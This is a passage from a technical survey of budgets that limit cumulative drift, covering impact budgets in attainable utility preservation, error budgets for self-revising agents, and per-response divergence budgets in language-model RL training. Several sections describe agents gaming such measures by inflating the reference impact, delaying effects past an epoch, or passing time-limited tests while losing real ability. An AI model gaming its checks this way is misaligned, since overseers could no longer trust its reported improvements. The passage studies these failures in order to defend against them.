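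A path budget that refills automatically does not limit total change. A budget of 20 units that refills every week allows 1,040 units in a year, so it limits only the average rate of change. To keep the limit on total drift, someone has to compare the agent with its original state before each refill, and either restore that state or deliberately accept the new one.

### The impact budget in attainable utility preservation

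Movement has an obvious unit, but impact on the world does not. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which sums AUP's penalty over all the steps of a plan, solves this by comparing each penalty with the impact of a small reference action, such as using a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. If *U* is the impact of that action and *N* the number of such units in the budget, the agent maximizes

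$$u'(\text{plan}) = u(\text{plan}) - \sum_k \frac{\text{Penalty}_k}{N\,U}$$

The original utility *u* lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no penalty. A plan whose penalties total more than *N* units therefore always scores worse than doing nothing.

Suppose the reference action has the same impact as draining one litre from a tank, and *N* is 5. The agent will never plan to drain more than five litres. Usually it will drain less, because each litre drained lowers its utility by 0.2. For a task worth 0.4, it will drain at most two litres.

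Turner's post counts past penalties against any plan that involves further action, but not against doing nothing, so the agent can always stop without exceeding its budget. In the post's example, an agent might be willing to press a button up to five times for an uncertain reward. If it ignored the penalties for earlier presses, it could make the same plan again after every failure and keep pressing indefinitely.

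An agent could also increase its budget by making the reference action have more impact. The post suggests penalizing any action expected to do that, and basing the budget on the smallest nonzero impact among about 50 similar actions and all earlier measurements. If the measured impact is zero, every action except doing nothing gets a prohibitive penalty, and the operators can take the agent offline.

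The budget covers one *epoch*, a period much longer than the agent's intended planning horizon, and then resets. With *N* = 5, an agent could drain a 100-litre tank over 20 epochs. The post also warns that an agent might delay an effect until after the epoch ends.

Nobody knows in advance which value of *N* is large enough to be useful and small enough to be safe. The proposal is to start with a very small budget, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the agent does something useful. If the agent's goal turns out to be bad, the agent will have had only a small budget for pursuing it. But the operators can't tell which new plans a larger budget permits until they try it.

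Abram Demski objected that this procedure invites abuse by greedy people, who will want a little more from the agent each time. Turner accepted the point but saw no way to find the right level automatically without building in human values. The repeated raises would be a form of cumulative drift in the operators' own decisions. If they raise a five-litre budget by 20% at a time, it exceeds the volume of the whole tank after 17 raises. Fixing a maximum before the first raise would help, provided the operators don't raise that too.

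### Error budgets for agents that revise themselves

Some AI agents now rewrite their own prompts, tools or code over many rounds. In each round, the agent proposes a change, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores higher. Because scores are noisy, a worthless change sometimes passes. If each of 40 worthless changes has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A 5% limit on each test's false-positive rate is therefore another per-step limit that allows errors to accumulate.

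Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total instead. The probability that any of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, even when they depend on one another. If attempt *k* has an error probability of at most αₖ, and these limits add up to at most δ, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. The table shows three ways to divide a total of 5% over 40 attempts:

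| Schedule | 1st attempt | 10th attempt | 40th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: δ/40 | 0.125% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Proportional to 1/*k* | 1.17% | 0.117% | 0.029% |
| δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)] | 2.5% | 0.045% | 0.003% |

The first two schedules need a maximum number of attempts, while the last can continue forever. Failed attempts also use up budget, because each one could have produced a false acceptance. For the same reason, restarting the software must not reset the count, and the system must reserve each allowance before it reads the test results.

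Smaller allowances require more evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a simple test detects a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β if the number of paired comparisons exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

For a gain of 0.1 and an 80% chance of detecting it, this comes to about 1,800 comparisons at an error limit of 5%. Under the δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)] schedule, it is about 3,300 at the tenth attempt and 4,000 at the fortieth. The number of comparisons grows slowly if the agent can keep collecting data. If it can't, the test starts to miss real improvements. With at most 512 comparisons, the chance that one of their tests would accept a gain of 0.1 fell from 28.7% at a 5% limit to 4.6% at the tenth attempt's limit. No test could have exceeded 14.6% at that stricter limit with that much data. An error budget can therefore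 nearly stop progress even though the budget never runs out.

Their simulations show a clear benefit from careful testing but not from the budget itself. In one, a program adjusted its own settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When it accepted changes after a brief screening, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that did not help. With a fuller test added, none of 2,000 runs did, whether the 5% limit applied to each test or to the whole run.

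In a set of artificial tasks, the run-level budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and final performance was lower in all four settings because the agent also rejected more real improvements.

This supports the choice in *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) to limit the error of each update but not of the whole run. The method compares the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right and by 0.5 whenever only the old one is, and accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often someone checks. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20. Under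 the δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)] schedule, the stake would have to reach 2,200 at the tenth attempt, which takes 19 wins in a row.

ZayxShawn tested the method on small language models that revised their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that scored higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost none, and accuracy stayed at its starting level. When there was one real improvement, a stricter method that controlled errors across rounds sometimes missed it. These runs were short, however, and a 5% limit on each proposal still permits an average of 50 false acceptances over 1,000 worthless proposals.

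The system in Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) keeps a fixed error budget for the whole run and allows changes only to a small adapter and the software around a frozen language model. On 52 programming tasks, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. The full system also used repeated sampling and self-repair, so these gains don't measure the effect of the budget alone.

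The same addition of error probabilities can support a guarantee about how much an agent has improved. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the guaranteed gains of accepted updates add up, and that the total error probability is no larger than the sum of the error probabilities at each step. For example, if each of ten accepted updates has a guaranteed gain of one percentage point with a 0.5% chance of error, the final agent is at least ten points better than the original with at least 95% probability. The guarantee holds only while the tasks and the scoring stay the same.

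### Distance from the original agent

An agent can improve on average and still become very different, so Cai and colleagues also bound the average absolute change in success rate per task. They add up these changes over all accepted updates to get a path length. By the triangle inequality, the agent's distance from the original is at most this length.

The bound is more useful when the agent starts with a high success rate. Suppose each update must add at least 5 points to the overall score through tasks the agent used to fail, and may change its success rate on other tasks by at most 2 points on average. Ignoring measurement error, an agent that starts with 90% success can change by at most 18.6 points per task in its first update. For an agent that starts at 50%, the limit is 97 points, and after a second update the bound exceeds 100 points and no longer rules anything out.

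Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply a path budget to training. They add up the learning rates of all the training steps and show that, under certain conditions, a cap on this sum limits the expected gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The bound is proportional to *M*e^(β*M*), where *M* is the sum and β measures how sharply the loss curves. With β = 1, raising the sum from 1 to 5 makes the bound 273 times as large. The result doesn't cover agents that choose their learning rates based on the training data, as a self-revising agent might well do.

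They also consider an agent that makes its own model more complex. Suppose it fits a polynomial to data and raises the degree by one whenever that improves the fit. Each edit is small and seems to help, but without a fixed maximum degree, the model eventually becomes too flexible for any amount of data to guarantee that it learned a real pattern. They prove that such a guarantee holds if and only if the whole set of models the agent can reach has limited complexity.

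If every accepted edit must also reduce the true error by a minimum amount, that requirement automatically limits the number of edits. An agent with a 30% error rate and a best achievable rate of 10% can accept at most ten edits if each must reduce the error by at least two percentage points.

SAHOO comes closest to a displacement cap. It stops a model's self-revision when drift from the initial model passes a threshold. It measures drift as a weighted sum of changes in meaning (0.38), in the statistical distribution of answers (0.29), in structure (0.21) and in vocabulary (0.12).

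Under these weights, a change in meaning can add at most 0.38 to the index, so even a complete reversal of meaning would not reach the threshold of 0.44 unless another component also rose. In 63 tests of truthfulness, the system recorded 170 violations of its separate content rules, including 91 fabrications, while average drift was only 0.354.

Quality scores rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness. But Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards, so it is unclear whether the cap prevented any drift. They also acknowledge that measuring from the original cannot reveal faults the original already had.

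### Passing every test while getting worse

Error budgets deal with noisy tests. A test can also be perfectly accurate about the wrong thing, and Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that drift can then continue through any number of rounds. In their example, a program counts as solving a task if it eventually gives the right answer, but the test stops each task after a time limit. Each revision makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail another. With ten tasks, the scores are:

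| Revision | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly | Failed | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test score rises in every round, so a rule that accepts every measured improvement accepts all five revisions, even though the program loses half of its real ability. With 2*k* tasks, the test score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. Dividing an error probability over the rounds would not help, because the test measures what it is supposed to measure, without statistical error.

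This example is constructed and doesn't show how often real agents decline this way, but it rules out any general guarantee that improvement on a time-limited test means real improvement. Moser and colleagues also prove that removing the time limit doesn't solve the problem. If a program can react to the test applied to it, no automatic test that always gives a result can accept every true improvement and reject everything else.

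Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine rounds and periodically re-testing with a larger one. In the example, a long enough limit would reveal the original program's slow solutions, and re-testing every two rounds would catch the decline after at most two tasks were lost. The developers need to keep the original program for this comparison. A larger limit has the same weakness, however, since a program could trade away solutions that take even longer. Moser and colleagues do not establish how fast such drift can grow when the agent adapts to the re-test schedule.

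## A running budget tested in language-model training

Few experiments isolate what a running budget adds to a per-step limit. Renjie Mao and colleagues at Tencent did so in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* by comparing DPPO's per-token limit with the same limit plus a running budget for the response. They call the combination cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization (CPPO). The 2025 paper *CPPO* describes an unrelated method of the same name, which speeds up training by discarding responses that contribute little to it.

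Each step is one token of a response. The training software made two to eight updates on each batch of responses, and after the first update the model being trained differed from the one that wrote the responses. Let *D*ₜ be the total variation distance between the two models' distributions for token *t*, given the text before it. DPPO ignores a token in the update if *D*ₜ exceeds a limit δ and the update would push that token's probability further from its original value. The limit does not depend on how much the distributions differed earlier in the response.

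### Why an early change counts for more

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the two models' distributions differ at only one position, by a total variation of 0.1. The models can then agree on that token 90% of the time, and in the other 10% the later tokens follow different prefixes. A difference at the first position affects 999 later tokens in a tenth of responses, or about 100 tokens on average, while a difference at the 900th affects an average of 10.

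The training data contain only the old model's beginnings, so the estimate of an update's benefit becomes less reliable as more tokens follow unfamiliar text. The estimate handles a change at one position correctly but goes wrong when changes at several positions interact. Mao and colleagues bound the error by

$$|\text{error}| \le 4\xi \sum_{1 \le i < j \le T} u_i\,\ell_j$$

where the sum covers every pair of tokens *i* and *j* with *i* the earlier, ξ is the largest possible reward, *u*ᵢ the average total variation at token *i*, and ℓⱼ the limit at token *j*. If the limit is the same everywhere, a change at the first of 1,000 tokens counts 999 times as much as the same change at the 999th.

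That ratio exaggerates the importance of position, because the bound combines the average change at the earlier token with the largest permitted change at every later one. If the size of each change did not depend on the preceding text, each pair of changes would contribute the product of their sizes, and an early change would count no more than a late one. The experiment described below, which shuffled the limits, gives better evidence that position matters.

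### How the allowance shrinks and recovers

CPPO lets an update push a token's probability further away only if

$$w_t D_t \le \min\{\delta,\; \delta + \delta_b W_{t-1} - S_{t-1}\}$$

Here *w*ₜ is the token's weight, *W*ₜ₋₁ is the total weight of the earlier tokens, *S*ₜ₋₁ is their weighted sum of divergences, and δ_b is the budget rate. The budget grows by δ_b for each unit of weight, and earlier divergence reduces it. The allowance cannot exceed the ordinary token limit.

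For example, let every weight be 1, the token limit 0.15 and the budget rate 0.015. If the first token changes by the full 0.15, the second may change by only 0.15 + 0.015 − 0.15 = 0.015. Each unchanged token adds 0.015 to the allowance, so nine such tokens restore the full 0.15. If every token changes as much as it can, the first changes by 0.15 and each later one by 0.015. Over 1,000 tokens the total is about 15, compared with 150 under the token limit alone.

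Unused budget carries over, so after 900 unchanged tokens, each of the last 100 could change by the full 0.15. CPPO applies its cap at every token, however, so the first 100 tokens can change by only about 1.6 in total. A cap on the average over the finished response would allow a total change of 15 in either the first or the last 100 tokens.

In the actual runs, the weights fall linearly from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the maximum length. Since the rule limits the weighted change, this raises the limit on *D*ₜ from 0.15 to almost 0.19.

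The budget also improves the theoretical guarantee. Under the token limit alone, the worst case is a change of 0.15 at every token. Under the budget, changes can be postponed but not brought forward, and later changes count less in the bound, so the worst case is a change of 0.015 at every token, apart from the extra allowance for the first. For 1,000 tokens, the amount subtracted from the estimated gain falls from about 45,000 times the largest reward to about 4,600 times.

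A simpler bound from Qi and colleagues subtracts a penalty of four times the largest reward for each unit of total divergence. The penalty is 600 without the budget and 60 with it. Even 60 is far too large to guarantee an improvement, so the case for CPPO depends on its experiments.

### Scores with and without the budget

Mao and colleagues trained four models from the open-weight Qwen3 family on about 17,000 mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Three were base models, which had only been pretrained, with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The fourth was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained further. Responses could run to about 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 for the largest model.

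The test set was the 90 problems from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American high-school competition. Each score is the average success rate over 16 attempts per problem, measured at the best checkpoint within a fixed number of training steps.

The comparison covered several other kinds of limit. One was GRPO with a raised upper clipping threshold. CISPO caps the ratio's influence but lets every token contribute. MinPRO uses the smallest ratio from earlier in the response. TRM-Max discards a whole response if the largest KL divergence at any of its tokens is too high, and TRM-Avg does so if the average is too high.

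| Model | CPPO | DPPO | GRPO | MinPRO | CISPO | TRM-Max | TRM-Avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, further trained | 31.88% | 28.19% | 27.91% | 27.71% | 28.82% | 25.21% | 26.87% |
| 1.7B base | 12.78% | 10.90% | 8.89% | 11.04% | 11.87% | 9.72% | 11.70% |
| 8B base | 31.11% | 28.89% | 23.96% | 29.72% | 29.58% | 26.73% | 27.98% |
| 30B base | 54.79% | 49.23% | 38.19% | 48.12% | Collapsed | 20.27% | 48.96% |

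The comparison with DPPO is the most informative because both methods used the same measure of divergence and the same basic token limit, which was 0.15 for the three smaller models and 0.20 for the largest. CPPO scored higher on all four models, by 3.69, 1.88, 2.22 and 5.56 percentage points. The 5.56-point gain, from 49.23% with DPPO to 54.79% with CPPO, is equivalent to solving about five more of the 90 problems in a typical attempt. On the small base model, the gain is fewer than two problems.

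The team reports no repeat runs, so the smaller gains could partly be luck. On the 8-billion-parameter model, DPPO beat CPPO on the 2026 problems, scoring 29.58% to 28.75%. On the largest model, CPPO beat DPPO on each of the three years' problems, so chance is a less likely explanation there.

Mao and colleagues link the largest gain to the longest responses, where an early change affects more later text. That is plausible, but the 30-billion-parameter model also had a different architecture and a looser token limit, and it was trained with eight updates per batch instead of two or four. Training the same model at several maximum lengths would separate the effect of length from the effects of these other differences.

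The budget was also looser on the base models than in the worked example. Their distributions shift a lot at the start of training, and a strict budget would have blocked much of the early learning. The team set the rate separately for each response, at the 90th percentile of its token divergences, but never below 0.02 or above 0.04. Within that range, a response that had drifted more got a larger budget. The further-trained model used a fixed rate of 0.015.

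### Which part of the rule helps?

On the further-trained model, the budget without position weights and the weights without the budget each beat DPPO, and the two together did best. The weights can only loosen the token limit, so their contribution can't come from restraining the model more. Assigning the same set of limits to tokens at random within each response did worse than keeping them in order, which suggests that putting the looser limits late in the response helps.

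Other tests used the 1.7-billion-parameter base model. Replacing total variation with KL divergence made little difference, as did moderate changes to the budget rate and the lowest weight. Another variant applied maximum and average KL thresholds to whole responses, with the same values as in the KL version of CPPO, but it only matched DPPO. CPPO's advantage therefore seems to come from enforcing the average at each point in the response and masking individual tokens, rather than from the particular thresholds.

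It is less clear when in training the budget helps. CPPO's lead over DPPO widened as training went on, which Mao and colleagues see as consistent with a budget that tightens as drift accumulates. But the budget tracks drift only within a response, and in their base-model runs it accounted for the largest share of masked tokens early in training, not late. Early protection may have lasting benefits, or the position weights may explain more of the later gap.

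All of these results come from the method's developers. Tencent's open training code, UniRL, includes a runnable CPPO recipe, which should make independent replication easier. The recipe uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, a simpler measure that performed about as well in the team's tests.

That measure can miss large changes. If the sampled token has probability 0.2 under both models while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the measure is zero even though the total variation is 0.6. The main experiments also tracked the 20 most likely tokens, which would detect this change.

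### Other limits on a whole response

CPPO caps a per-token average, so the permitted total still grows with length. At a rate of 0.015, the total is about 15 for 1,000 tokens and 240 for 16,000. Even a total of 15 allows two models to almost never produce the same text, because a small chance of differing at each of 1,000 tokens makes it nearly certain that they differ somewhere.

A fixed total per response would avoid this growth. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe C-DPPO, which divides such a total among the tokens. They used it to train two coding agents and compared these, on 100 terminal tasks, with agents trained by DPPO. With the smaller model, the C-DPPO agent solved 37 tasks and the DPPO agent solved 34. With the larger model, they solved 44 and 41. Differences of three tasks could easily be due to chance. In an audit, the researchers also found that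 the budget held in only about 90% of cases.

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the combined probability ratio of all the text up to each token, and lets the permitted KL divergence grow in proportion to length. The researchers used the same 30-billion-parameter base model as the CPPO team and a version of the same mathematics data, and averaged three runs per method. EPIC scored 39.3% across four competitions, and the best of five other methods scored 35.5%.

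The EPIC experiments did not include DPPO or CPPO, and their scores are not comparable with those from the CPPO experiments. For example, GRPO with a raised upper threshold scored 30.8% on the 2024 AIME problems in the EPIC experiments and 43.75% in the CPPO experiments.

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to masking single tokens. They argue that if a response has drifted too far, masking some of its tokens leaves the others in training with the same outdated context. Their method discards the whole response when its average divergence is too high. With this method, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model remained stable for 6,000 updates, and the model's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. When they masked individual tokens instead, training collapsed near update 1,200.

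This seems to contradict the CPPO results, in which discarding whole responses did no better than DPPO on three of the four models. The methods differ in many other ways, and Hu and colleagues did not test CPPO. The longest CPPO comparison covered 1,120 training steps, which may be too few to reveal a late collapse.

### Masking does not pull the model back

When a response exceeds its budget, CPPO masks some tokens, removing their terms from the update, but it does not return the model to an earlier state. As with PPO's clipping, updates for other tokens can still change a masked token's probability. The running sum also includes the divergence at masked tokens. If the sum grows too large, the allowance falls below zero, and CPPO blocks every update that would move a token's probability further from its old value until enough tokens with little divergence have passed. Updates that move a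 probability back towards its old value are still allowed, but there may be none.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* that the test for "outward" can also be wrong. Suppose the old model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the new model gives them 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. The second token was sampled and earned a high reward. Raising its probability moves it further from 0.1, so DPPO and CPPO would block the update. But the update would take probability from the first token, which is already much more likely than under the old model, and so bring the two distributions closer together. Zhou and colleagues propose predicting the change in the whole distribution instead, although their prediction also ignores the effects of other tokens' updates.

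Mao and colleagues tried a soft version of their mask, which shrinks an update near the limit instead of removing it. It performed about as well as the hard version, but it never reverses an update. Yao and colleagues' method does reverse the update once a token has passed its limit, but it applies the limit to each token separately. A natural next experiment would be to combine that reversal with a running budget.

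### Drift over the whole of training

The budget resets with every response, and its reference point, the model that generated the data, changes with each new batch. If successive batches each shifted a token's distribution by 0.015 in the same direction, the total variation from the original model could reach its maximum of 1 after 67 batches while every response stayed within its budget.

The CPPO runs also had no KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, so the training objective did not limit total drift. Such a penalty, or a second budget carried from batch to batch, would limit it.

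The reported scores measure only success at competition mathematics, so they can't show how much drift occurred over training. Mao and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still refused harmful requests or kept their other abilities. A higher score doesn't indicate that a model stayed close to its original behaviour, since the model had to change to solve problems it used to fail.
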